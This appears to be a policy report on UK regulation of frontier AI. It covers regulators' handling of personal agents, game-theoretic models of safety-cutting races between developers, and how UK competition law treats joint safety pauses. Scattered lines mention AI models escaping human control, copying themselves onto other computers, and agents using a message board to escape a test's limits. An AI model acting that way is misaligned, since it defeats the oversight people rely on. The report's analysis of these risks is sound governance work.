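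The business committee thought Britain could combine the two approaches. It suggested that Britain might need targeted laws for known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, along with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The CMA could enforce some consumer rights under such a system, but it would be a poor choice to decide how much catastrophic risk a developer may take. The committee said that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable.

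### The regulators' letter on personal agents

The regulators do not appear to have asked for the missing powers, at least over personal AI agents, which can shop, book travel or manage email for their users. On 16 November 2026 the CMA, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commission (the data protection regulator), working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published a letter to ministers on these products. The DRCF (2026) said the letter was meant to update ministers on the regulators' joint work and set out what they expect of firms that launch agents. Its description did not mention any request for new powers.

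The letter followed a joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), which explained how existing law applies to personal agents. The regulators had good reason to start with existing law, since consumer law, data protection and financial regulation already cover many of the ways an agent might harm its own user.

But the regulators did complain to ministers that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). They wanted firms to talk to them before launching agents. AISI has much the same problem with developers, although the regulators can at least investigate and fine a company that breaks the law.

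Meta's release of its personal agent, Muse, in Britain eight days later, on 24 November, showed what such talks can achieve. The CMA (2026) said that it had spent several weeks in discussions with Meta after the company told it about the planned launch. Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA also said that suppliers must put customers' safety and security "at the heart of design", make the risks clear and let people control how much an agent does on its own. It promised to monitor how Muse worked in practice.

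This intervention was useful, and it came before release, when AISI would also want to examine a model. But the CMA reported changes to a contract and none to the model. If Muse had a hidden flaw that let criminals use it to attack other people's computers, fairer terms would not have protected the victims. The CMA also could not have required Meta to let AISI look for the flaw before launch.

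## Would more competition between developers make the race more dangerous?

The CMA's powers leave gaps, but a more serious objection is that using them could make frontier AI more dangerous. In *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?*, a study for the Regulatory Policy Institute, Pryor (2025) argues that competition interventions in digital markets have often rested on faulty economic assumptions and had unintended consequences. He worries that repeating these mistakes with frontier AI could undermine its safe development.

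Race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to cut safety work so as not to fall behind, are one way this could happen. The argument has three premises:

1. A competition remedy adds a frontier developer or helps weaker ones catch up with the leader.
2. Developers with more rivals, or closer ones, put less effort into safety.
3. Less effort on safety makes a disaster more likely.

If all three are true, a regulator that reduces the share of the market held by a few firms also raises the chance of a disaster. The argument is about severe harms, such as a biological attack or a model that escapes human control. It is much weaker for faults that harm a product's own customers.

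### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have mostly studied the second premise. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a ceiling, µ. Each then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of coming first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

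The other two variables are the number of teams, n, and their enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. It does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When the ceiling µ is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

If µ and e are both 1 and two teams race without knowing anyone's capability, even their own, both will choose s = 0.5 in the model. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither team could do better by changing its own choice alone. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, since its AI would avoid disaster half the time and a rival's success is worth nothing, so it would gain 0.005. But the cut would also make a disaster one percentage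 point more likely whenever the team won, which would be about half the time, so it would also lose 0.005 and gain nothing overall.

With a third team, the same cut still brings a gain of 0.005, but each team wins only a third of the time, so the expected loss falls to about 0.0033. All three teams therefore reduce their precautions until s reaches one third. The chance of a disaster, which the model gives as 1 − µ/(en), rises from 50% to 67%. With five teams it would be 80%. Extra teams increase the risk because each team thinks someone else will probably win, so its own recklessness will probably not matter.

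#### When extra teams raise the risk

The formula applies only if µ is less than e times n. Otherwise, every team chooses complete safety. For example, with µ at 1 and enmity (how much teams dislike losing) at 0.5, two teams would run no risk, but adding a third would raise the chance of disaster to 33%. Enmity can therefore matter as much as the number of teams.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. If they all know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, it can choose a safety level of 0.8 if its lead is 0.8, but only 0.1 if its lead is 0.1. In this version, a close rival raises the risk even if the number of teams stays the same, and adding teams always raises it.

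If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams raise the risk when µ is low but reduce it when µ is high. When µ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safest when nobody knew anything about capabilities. That result would weigh against a regulator's case for more transparency, but it depends on the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models a race between two developers in which luck also plays a part. When both developers know both capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut more corners if they are close. If luck matters enough, the first effect is larger, and this shared knowledge is often safer than each developer knowing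 only its own capability.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This made the race more dangerous, partly because developers that are behind cut more corners and partly because each developer can rely on the other's precautions. A competition remedy that keeps a weak developer in business could therefore add to the danger even if that developer never catches up.

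But helping a weak developer does not always put more pressure on the leader. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, describes competitive pressure as the amount by which extra effort improves a competitor's chance of winning. It can be high when two rivals are close, but it disappears if one is so far ahead that effort makes no difference. A remedy that moves a developer from three years behind to two may change the race very little.

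### More developers or a bigger prize?

A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), separates the number of developers from the reward for coming first. It follows AI labs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that moves more slowly reaches each dangerous stage better prepared. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs, but a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

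With three labs, each will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.005 from each lab counting only its own third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 from the fear of losing the prize. If the labs had to move at one common pace, only the 0.0025 for impatience would remain, because one of them would win the prize however slowly they all went.

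Gan gives these results for different numbers of labs:

| Number of labs | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a third lab makes the race far more dangerous than adding a fourth does, and adding a fifth makes no difference, because by then the labs are already putting everything they can into capability.

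The percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the pull of the prize so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. For the table, he also assumed that, at a given pace, the total danger does not depend on the number of labs. When he instead gave each lab its own fixed amount of danger, the labs sometimes slowed as others joined, but the total risk still rose with each added lab up to five, the most he tried.

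When Gan kept three labs but halved the advantage of arriving first, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 49%. That is slightly lower than the 53% he found with only two labs and the full advantage. Competition authorities often try to weaken this kind of advantage, for instance by making it easier for customers to switch to a product that arrives later. Such a remedy could therefore help more rivals survive and still make the race safer.

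*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about when companies release their products. In its model, two firms can each launch an AI product now or test it first. Launching first wins a larger share of the market, because early users provide data that improve the product, and they may later find it hard to leave. Both firms may therefore launch too soon. This is more likely when the advantage of being first is large and when the firms use similar technology, so that if one product is safe the other probably is too. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci recommend reducing that advantage, although they doubt that policymakers have many tools for doing so.

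Competition can also make firms too slow to launch in this model, because each may wait for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period with no further harm. Withdrawal may work for a faulty chatbot, but it would be little help with an AI system that had copied itself onto other computers.

#### Money, restraint and fear

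Adding developers can affect risk differently from giving existing developers more resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. If there are only a few firms, giving each one more resources makes the outcome safer, even though AGI arrives sooner. Above a certain number of firms, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous.

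Above that number, firms also keep racing when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

Two rivals may nevertheless slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that both risk losing all their future profits if the leading AI model gets too far ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds, which is another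 reason to doubt that ignorance is safest. But the paper considers only two firms, so it does not show that five would restrain themselves as easily.

An experiment also provides some evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but each one increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

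The researchers had predicted that players facing a maximum risk of 90% would play more safely than those facing 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also made unsafe moves more common, while being ahead tended to make them less common.

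This supports the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals. It also complicates the second premise, because a remedy that helps a struggling developer catch up might make that developer less desperate. But every player had one opponent, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding rivals. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer could harm people outside the race.

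The second premise is therefore plausible but not a general law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, reasonably argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone relying on the premise needs to show competition's effects in the setting in question. The results of the models here are most consistent on the danger of a large reward for being first. They vary more on the effect of adding another rival when several developers are already racing.

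### Speed as well as safety work

The third premise is nearly always right, but it leaves out a large part of the danger. When Gan raised the share of computing power that each of three labs spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. The labs felt safer and sped up, raising their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, which kept the risk from falling further. If they had all kept to a common pace chosen to maximise their joint value, the same safety spending would have cut the risk to about 4%.

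A competition remedy could therefore increase the danger even if no developer dismissed any safety researchers. If it made every developer release models a few months sooner, researchers would have less time to learn from each model before the next one arrived.

Competition looks less dangerous when AI errors do less harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that provides an AI model and several firms that build it into their products. One example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because a firm whose product makes fewer costly mistakes can take customers from the others.

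But the provider may spend too little on safety, because the agencies do not pay it for the full benefit of a safer AI model. A legal minimum standard would raise safety spending in Tsoy's model, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

This is good news for the CMA's work on products that use AI. It is less relevant to the deconcentration argument, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and Tsoy's main model has only one provider. Competition between travel agencies may improve their chatbots, but that does not show how OpenAI would respond to another rival at the frontier.

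### What a dominant developer would cost

The deconcentration argument also treats a market with fewer developers as the safe alternative. Vipra and Korinek (2023) offer some support for this view in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Training a leading model costs a great deal while each extra use costs little, so the market tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. A firm with few rivals might give more weight to accidents and misuse, since it would face less pressure to release products quickly and cut back on safety research.

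But, like Cardell, they also worry that concentration could leave many organisations depending on one model, and they add that a very powerful developer may gain too much influence over its regulators. They therefore recommend keeping the market open to new entrants while regulating the most capable models directly, including for safety, much as governments regulate public utilities. Britain is much better equipped to keep the market open than to regulate the models directly.

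A monopolist is not always careful either. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm has the right incentives only if its share of the harm from its product equals its share of the benefit. If it would keep half the benefit of an early launch as profit but pay for only a tenth of the damage from a disaster, it would launch too readily even without a competitor.

#### Concentrated power

The worst harm from a single winner might be political. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how AI that automates its own development could give one company a huge lead, and how a few people commanding a vast AI workforce could then seize power over existing institutions or make them obsolete. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a similar outcome, where human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats it as a tail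 risk, unlikely but very severe.

Experts worry about both racing and concentrated power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds and showed them one another's reasons each time. Competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power were both among the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm over the next five years. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% if governments and companies took no new measures. The definition of catastrophic harm covered financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths.

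When the experts assumed practical measures to reduce the risks, their estimate for the centralisation of power remained above 10%, but their estimate for competitive dynamics did not. These opinions may be badly wrong, but they suggest that racing may be easier to manage than centralised power. That would be a reason to regulate a race between several developers before accepting a monopoly as the solution.

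Rivals also make it easier for outsiders to check what a developer is doing. If Anthropic shows that its agents resist a certain attack, OpenAI's customers can ask why OpenAI's agents do not. Safety researchers who think their employer is reckless can move to another company. A developer that refuses AISI access looks bad when its rivals have agreed, whereas one far ahead of everyone else could refuse much more easily.

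Anthropic has a more hopeful version of this idea, a "race to the top" in which a leading developer shows that it can put safety first and others have to follow. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that competitive pressure can bring some improvements, because customers complain when models are unreliable or untrustworthy. But customers can complain only about what they notice, and they may never learn that a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

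### How close the race already is

Whether a remedy narrows the gap between developers depends partly on how wide the gap is now. According to *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, an article by the economic consultancy Fideres, the leading models overtake one another every few months, and the best is usually only narrowly ahead. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many tests. Fable had been released only eight days earlier.

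Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in early December. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The gap may be larger for some dangerous skills. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so a company could have a larger lead than the public can see.

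The second premise may therefore describe a danger that already exists rather than one that British remedies would create. Five American developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. In the main version of Gan's model, four labs are enough to make everyone race at full speed. An extra rival would do more harm if one developer had a long lead that it could use to work on safety.

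*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) also describes fierce competition among the leading developers, but warns that the market could later tip towards one of them. If that happened, both the deconcentration argument and the case against leaving so much power with one company would become more important.

### What UK remedies would change

Most frontier developers train their models abroad and sell them worldwide, so a British remedy can greatly improve British customers' choices while hardly affecting how quickly a laboratory in California develops new models.

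#### Blocked mergers

The argument that more developers would make the race more dangerous is strongest for mergers, because a merger decision can directly change the number of developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to merge and the CMA blocked the deal, there would be one more frontier developer than if it had gone ahead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and in Gan's model, going from three labs to two reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%.

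The CMA has also not yet faced a merger between frontier developers. A merger today would leave several other developers in the race and might do little to slow them. If it gave the new company a commanding lead, it would also bring the political dangers of concentration. The merging companies could not win clearance just by arguing that the public would be safer.

The five AI deals that the CMA reviewed were four partnerships and a hiring deal. Blocking an investment could reduce the number of serious competitors. If regulators had stopped Amazon and Google from investing in Anthropic, Anthropic might have fallen behind unless it found other backers. If Google bought Anthropic outright, however, two frontier developers would have a single owner.

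#### Easier cloud switching

If the CMA returned to cloud services and made switching providers easier, it would probably not create another frontier developer. Cheaper data transfers would not give a new company tens of thousands of AI chips or the people who know how to use them.

Existing developers might get computing power on slightly better terms, which could bring the weaker ones a little closer to the leader. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a narrower gap would speed up development but might make it safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are racing. The effect would be small if the rules covered only cloud services in Britain.

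Easier switching would also help a bank that wants to move to a cloud with a better choice of AI models. If customers can leave, being the first to sign them up is worth less. Gan suggests that this could ease the race, as do Choi and colleagues. But when customers can switch in an afternoon, a developer may lose them each time a rival releases a better model, and may rush out its next one in response. Gan's model has one prize at the end of the race, so it does not show which effect would be stronger in a market with new releases every few weeks.

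#### Default-choice rules

A default-choice rule might require Google to offer its users a choice of assistants, or stop Microsoft from favouring Copilot in Word. The European Union has gone further than the UK. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, supports draft rules that would make Google give rival assistants the same kind of access to Android phones as its own assistant has. A rival could respond when the user calls it, see relevant information and carry out tasks on the phone.

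Rules like these would mostly move customers between companies that are already in the race. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain at the expense of Google and Microsoft. Suppose Britain provides 4% of the world's revenue from AI assistants and a rule moves a tenth of that British revenue to other developers. That would be 0.4% of worldwide revenue, which is unlikely to decide who builds the next leading model. If the EU, the United States and Japan adopted similar rules, the effect could be much larger.

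Default-choice rules also affect what developers compete on. A company that cannot rely on its control of people's phones has to offer an assistant that users prefer. That may be a more reliable one, but it could also be one that refuses too little.

#### Data access

Giving rivals access to the data a leading company gathers from its users would weaken the advantage of being first, but it would also help them catch up. Weakening that advantage makes the race safer in Gan's model, while catching up makes it more dangerous in the version of the 2013 model where everyone knows everyone's capabilities.

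The UK's existing rule, which lets people transfer their own Google search data, is too limited to have much effect on the race between frontier developers. A rival assistant could use someone's search history to suggest a better restaurant, but that would hardly help its developer build a more capable model. A rule that made Google share the search records of millions of people would do more for rival search services, but it would not give a new frontier developer the computing power and research it needs.

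Forcing a leading developer to share its research or its models would be far more drastic. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow down, because none could get ahead and each would take account of all the danger it created. But real publication is rarely immediate or complete, and foreign rivals can read it too. Publication could also give a criminal gang the means to build a powerful model without the original developer's safeguards.

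## Does competition law stop developers from cooperating on safety?

If rivalry makes developers hurry, they could agree to slow down together. Anthropic came close to proposing this in 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow or pause its frontier work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The CMA, which enforces that law in Britain, could punish developers for a pause that a safety regulator would have welcomed.

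UK competition law generally allows developers to share safety information and agree on tests. But a binding agreement to stop developing or releasing models would probably be illegal unless ministers used their power to exempt it.

### The ban on anti-competitive agreements

The *Competition Act 1998* bans agreements between businesses that have the object or effect of preventing, restricting or distorting competition in the UK, a rule known as the Chapter I prohibition. The Act's examples include fixing prices, sharing out markets, and agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". An agreement to stop training larger models closely fits the last of these. It would also be void, so a developer could not sue a rival for breaking it by resuming training early.

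Companies can break the ban without signing anything, because it also covers "concerted practices". The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) describes these as rivals knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Two chief executives could break the ban by telling each other over dinner that they would hold back their next models until the spring, and then doing so.

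Since January 2025, the UK ban on anticompetitive agreements has also covered agreements that companies carry out entirely abroad, if these are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the UK. An agreement to pause between developers in California would delay the models that British customers can buy, so it could well meet this test.

For most agreements, the CMA has to compare competition with what it would have been without the agreement, looking at prices, output, quality, variety and innovation. But some agreements, which lawyers call restrictions "by object", are so harmful by nature that the CMA does not have to prove their effects. Its examples include agreeing to limit output and paying a competitor to delay a launch, as the drug company GSK did to hold back cheaper copies of an antidepressant.

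An agreement can have an anti-competitive object even if it also has other aims. The CMA illustrates this with a plan by Irish beef processors to pay some processors to leave an industry that had too many plants. They argued that this would make the industry more efficient, but in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice treated the plan as a restriction by object.

Delaying a model resembles limiting output because customers get less than they otherwise would. A software company that expected a better coding model in March might have to wait until June. Until then, developers could keep charging the same prices for their old models because no rival would release a better one.

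### Four kinds of cooperation

#### Sharing incident reports

OpenAI would be unlikely to break competition law by telling Anthropic and Google how its agents used a message board to escape the limits of a test, so that they could close the same gap. The three companies would still compete on price, quality and release dates. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have an arrangement for sharing safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that few details of the arrangement are public.

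The risk comes from any commercial information in the report. If OpenAI added that the repairs would delay its next model by three months, Anthropic would know it could take its time or keep its prices up. The CMA lists exchanges of competitively sensitive information as an example of restrictions by object. A careful lawyer would therefore remove release dates, prices and customers' names before OpenAI sent the report.

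#### Agreeing on common tests

If developers used the same tests, buyers could compare models more easily, which is good for competition. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. They also had a commercial reason, since access to an unreleased model would show a rival what is coming. Developers that wanted to test each other's unreleased models would need to keep the testers apart from the staff who plan products and prices.

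A common standard becomes a problem when companies agree not to do better than it. Under the CMA's guidance on environmental agreements, an agreement that limits competitors' ability to innovate to meet or exceed an environmental goal could restrict competition by object, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance*.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Their engineers had been meeting to discuss the technology, which would have been lawful on its own. If AI developers agreed that none of them would spend more than a fortnight testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon, they would be doing much the same thing. A common testing standard should therefore set a minimum that any developer is free to exceed.

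#### A shared auditor that triggers pauses

Developers could also hire the same auditor to test all their models. If the auditor gave each developer only its own model's results and let it decide how to respond, the CMA would have little to object to. In a stronger version, each developer would also promise the auditor to pause when a rival's model failed. Google and Anthropic, for example, would have no contract with each other, but a dangerous result for Google's model would require Anthropic to pause too.

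Separate contracts would not exempt this arrangement from competition law. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post about pricing algorithms, warns that rivals can act illegally by exchanging information indirectly through a third party. Anthropic would learn from the auditor's notice that Google had a serious problem and would probably be late with its next model. Each developer would also have signed expecting the others to stop when it did.

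Felstead thinks an American court might treat this design more leniently than a direct agreement to pause, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. Those features would help in Britain too, because they make it harder for developers to call a pause whenever it suits them.

Making AISI the auditor would not solve the problem either. Schedule 3 of the Competition Act excludes agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement, but the requirement must have legal force in the UK. Neither a request from AISI nor a Californian law would qualify. If Parliament gave AISI the power to order a pause, developers could obey the order together without breaking the Chapter I prohibition. The lack of a frontier AI bill therefore makes voluntary cooperation riskier for developers.

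#### A binding joint pause

The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and hold back similar models. Other developers would hear about the failure and do the same. They would then investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume work only once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

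Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the plan, and Felstead assessed each of them under American law:

| Design | How it works | Risk in the US, according to Felstead | Likely position in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little | Lawful if the developers have no understanding with one another |
| Shared auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses if any model fails | Significant, but easier to defend than a direct agreement | Probably restricts competition, so needs an exemption or a ministerial order |
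| Pausing agreement | Developers contract with one another to pause | Considerable; a court might refuse to consider the safety benefits | Probably a restriction by object; an exemption is possible but hard to get |
| Legal requirement | A law obliges developers to pause | None | None, if the requirement has legal force in the UK |

Felstead points out that the measures that make a pause credible also make it easier to challenge in court. Developers can easily break a promise that has no checks or penalties, but once they add notices, inspections and penalties, they have written down the terms of an agreement between competitors.

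A safety agreement could also break competition law before anyone acts on it. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains that EU competition law applies to an agreement even if the companies never carry it out. UK law is modelled on EU law, so a contract to pause if a future model proves dangerous could be illegal from the day the developers sign it. Anthropic's public offer is not an agreement, because nobody has accepted it. But if its rivals responded by stopping work, the CMA could ask whether the companies had reached an understanding.

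The "assist clause" in OpenAI's charter raises a similar question. It says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly help a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead argues that the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

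### How British law compares

American courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But they automatically condemn price-fixing and agreements to limit output, whatever the companies' reasons. If a court put a joint pause in this category, the developers could not defend it by showing that it made a disaster less likely.

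A safety justification might not help developers much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would endanger the public. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of American competition law. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic about frontier AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But developers would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test that argument.

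EU law is closer to Britain's. Hua and Belfield examined 14 ways for AI companies to cooperate under it and concluded that, with careful design, these should not raise serious competition concerns. They are much more optimistic than Felstead is about pauses, partly because their list includes exchanging information and setting standards, which are much easier to defend. They accept that companies can rarely justify a restriction by object.

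*Wouters* (2002) offers a possible way around the ban on anticompetitive agreements. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. British courts can still draw on EU judgments from before Brexit. But the Dutch bar had a public role in regulating its profession, and OpenAI and Google have no such role.

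British law is more flexible than American law in two ways. Companies can try to justify any agreement, even one that restricts competition by object, though they have to prove their case. And a minister can exempt an agreement without a new Act of Parliament, whereas Felstead looks to Congress for a secure exemption in the United States.

The financial risk is also lower, because British courts do not triple damages, but it is not negligible. Hua and Belfield cite a £14 billion claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers. Mastercard later settled it for £200 million. Executives who secretly agree to limit supply can go to prison, but the criminal offence does not cover arrangements that companies properly publish in advance.

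### How developers could get permission

#### The section 9 exemption

Under section 9 of the *Competition Act 1998*, an agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It helps to improve production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving the benefit.
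4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

An agreement to share incident reports or run common tests might not restrict competition, and if it did, it could probably meet these conditions. Each condition would be harder for a joint pause to meet. Developers could argue that safer models are a form of technical progress, but Hua and Belfield explain that companies must show how likely the benefits are, how large they would be and how the agreement would produce them.

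Suppose a three-month pause would cost consumers £300 million in delayed improvements, and a disaster would cost them £1 trillion. If the pause cut the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit would be £1 billion, well worth the cost. If it cut the probability by only 0.01 percentage points, the benefit would be £100 million, less than the pause cost. Nobody can measure the probability of such a disaster accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

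The developers would also have to show that the benefits went to consumers of the affected products, but many of the people a pause protects may not use those products. The CMA has relaxed its approach to this requirement for climate change, but not for AI safety.

Race dynamics could help developers meet the third condition. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on, which suggests that only a joint promise would work. But the CMA would ask whether a shorter pause, or one limited to the dangerous capability, would be enough. Race dynamics also make the fourth condition harder to meet. Every leading developer needs to join, because one that stays out can overtake the rest and defeat the purpose of the pause, but if they all join, customers lose the competition to release better models.

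The exemption would be most useful for a brief pause over a specific danger, such as a newly discovered way to extract instructions for making a nerve agent from models. Developers that agreed to withhold only the affected models for three weeks, while competing on everything else, would have a much better case for exemption than developers that agreed to stop all frontier training for a year.

#### Advice from the CMA

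Developers now have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Until 2004, they could have asked the CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading, to approve an agreement, and it could have attached conditions to its approval. That system would have suited an AI pause rather well.

The CMA now offers something similar, though less secure, for environmental agreements. Companies can describe their plan and get informal guidance on whether it is likely to be lawful. In 2023, for example, the CMA advised the Fairtrade Foundation on a plan for supermarkets to commit to buying more Fairtrade products. The CMA has also said it does not expect to fine companies that discussed an agreement with it and dealt with its concerns.

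The CMA could extend its guidance service to AI safety without any change in the law. It could tell developers which details to leave out of an incident report, when they may test one another's unreleased models, and how an auditor should handle the results. AISI could advise the CMA on whether a danger was serious enough to justify restricting competition.

Neither the CMA nor ministers appear to have said publicly how the Chapter I prohibition applies to AI safety agreements. The CMA's *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025) does not mention them. But it gives an email address for evidence that legal uncertainty is putting companies off useful cooperation, and says the CMA may be able to step in. The CMA particularly wants to hear from companies in the government's eight industrial strategy sectors, which include digital technology. A developer worried about sharing safety information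 could start by writing to the CMA.

The CMA's advice cannot change what the Act means or stop a customer from suing. For more certainty, the CMA could recommend a block exemption, an order by ministers that makes a whole category of agreements lawful. The agreements must be of a kind likely to meet the section 9 conditions, so this would work better for sharing incident reports than for long pauses.

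#### A ministerial order

The Secretary of State can also exclude an agreement that does not meet the section 9 conditions from the ban, under Schedule 3 of the *Competition Act 1998*, if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The order can cover one agreement or a class of agreements, apply only in certain circumstances, and treat the ban as never having applied.

Ministers used this power several times during the pandemic. An order in March 2020 let supermarkets work together to keep food on the shelves. Others covered health services, dairy produce and ferries across the Solent. In 2021 ministers made orders for carbon dioxide, during a shortage, and for football broadcasting rights, so that the Premier League could renew its television deals without an auction. If the reasons for the football order were exceptional and compelling enough, the reasons for letting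 developers agree to contain a dangerous AI model would surely qualify too.

Such an order could require that an independent test trigger the pause, set a date for it to end and forbid the developers from discussing prices. It would let ministers permit a pause quickly, but it would not let them force developers to take part.

Schedule 3 also lets ministers exclude an agreement if doing so would avoid a conflict with Britain's international obligations. If the Manchester Compact became a binding treaty that provided for joint pauses, ministers could use this power to protect developers that complied. A non-binding declaration would probably not be enough.

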